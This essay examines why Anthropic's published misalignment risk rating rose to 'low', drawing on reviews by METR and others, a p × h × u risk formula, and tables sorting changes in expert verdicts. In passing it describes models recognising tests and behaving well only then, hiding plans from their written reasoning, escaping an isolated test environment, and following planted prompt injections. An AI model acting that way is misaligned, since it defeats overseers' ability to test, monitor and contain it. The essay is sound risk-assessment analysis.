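Anthropic publishes its own estimates of the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe by acting against human intentions, and its rating has risen over the past year. It described the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, its models of summer 2025, as "very low but not negligible", and gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating in February 2026. That spring, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as still very low but higher than before. In August it raised the rating to "low".

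The rating covers much less than the word "risk" suggests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz quotes the document's definition of misalignment. A model's processing is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave). Sloppy code and honest mistakes don't count. The rating therefore excludes an agent that misreads a request and wipes a folder. It also excludes any harm short of a catastrophe. The rating can be "low" even when an action check misses 17% of overeager actions.

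Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents to explain why the rating rose. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's argument alone still led to "very low", but the company chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. Both accounts can be true, since a company has good reason to be less certain after its monitoring misses incidents.

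Anthropic was also less sure of what its newest models could do. Axios quotes it as admitting that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The size of the improvement in the unreleased Model 2, for example, appears to depend on the measure. Mowshowitz puts it about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of capabilities. The gap looks much larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

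The August report divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

p × h × u,

where p is the probability that the misalignment exists, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum over the three kinds. Mowshowitz objects that this is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the three factors. That is a fair criticism, because Anthropic mostly estimates them in phrases such as "somewhat likely". The formula is still useful for seeing what a verdict depends on.

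In October, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In terms of the formula, they agreed that the product was small but did not accept Anthropic's case that p and u were small.

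Quoting only the agreement therefore leaves out the more important half of the review. A verdict that depends on limited capabilities holds only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly warns that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as pursuing a plan without revealing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

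METR had raised related concerns before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 was not very capable. In March 2026, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, it would pass, and p would look smaller than it is.

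METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) follows the same pattern on a different risk, that AI will speed up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, verdicts that depend on the models' limited capabilities now become outdated about twice as fast.

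Anthropic replied publicly to this November work in the letter to parliament, dated 4 December, in which White wrote that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions about the speed of its research. The letter does not address the October criticism that the evidence could not rule out misalignment.

### Three reasons a verdict changes

An expert verdict can change because safeguards improved, because models became more capable, or because better tests and new incidents revealed something that was already true. It matters which one happened. As an invented example, suppose misalignment has a 1% probability and would cause 1,000 units of harm without safeguards, which fail to prevent 20% of that harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2, or 2 units.

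| What happens next | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring halves the share of harm that gets through | 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 | 1 |
| A new model could do three times as much harm | 0.01 × 3,000 × 0.1 | 3 |
| A better test shows that 40% was getting through all along | 0.01 × 3,000 × 0.4 | 12 |

After the second step, the company can truthfully advertise that its monitoring is twice as good, although the risk is higher than at the start. After the third, the estimate is four times as high, but the risk has not increased. The earlier estimate was too low, and a company that had never run the better test would still report 3.

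The main changes since 2024 can be sorted the same way. Some of these classifications are debatable because few published comparisons were designed to separate the reasons.

| Change in the verdict | Main reason | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents go from unreliable to completing some tasks that take people weeks | More capable models | Different tests |
| Models hallucinate less | More capable models | Training that discourages guessing, probably |
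| Fewer prompt injections succeed | Models that resist them better | Better safeguards, such as Codex's Auto-review |
| Hallucination detectors turn out weaker than first reported | Better tests | – |
| Anthropic first advises against replacing careful review with auto mode, then makes it the default | Comparison with average users instead of careful ones | New tests of users; some improvement in the check |
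| OpenAI's "highly isolated" test environment turns out to have a way out | Evidence from an incident | More capable models, which found the flaws |
| Anthropic's risk rating rises from "very low" to "low" | Evidence from incidents | More capable models; tests that no longer register progress |
| The Singapore Consensus adds societal resilience | Evidence from incidents | More capable models |
| Bias disappears from the International AI Safety Report | A narrower scope | – |

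Better safeguards are not the main reason for any of these changes, though they would be for the third row if training a model to resist prompt injection counted as a safeguard. This conclusion also partly reflects how little developers publish. Crediting a safeguard with an improvement requires testing the old and new versions on the same cases, ideally with the same model. Apollo Research's retest of auto mode did this, but such comparisons are rare.

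As models become more capable, expert verdicts improve in some respects and worsen in others. Newer models make fewer factual errors and follow fewer planted instructions, so a user who gives them the same small task as last year is probably safer. But they also receive larger tasks and more access, can find ways out of a sandbox that held earlier models, and are better at recognising when they are being tested. A developer can therefore report fewer errors and a higher risk at the same time without contradicting itself.

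Tests can also get worse without anyone changing them. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the test can no longer show which is more capable. If models recognise the test, their good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. In either case, the published verdict may stay the same while the risk rises. When a company repeats last year's rating, readers should check whether last year's tests could still detect an increase in risk.
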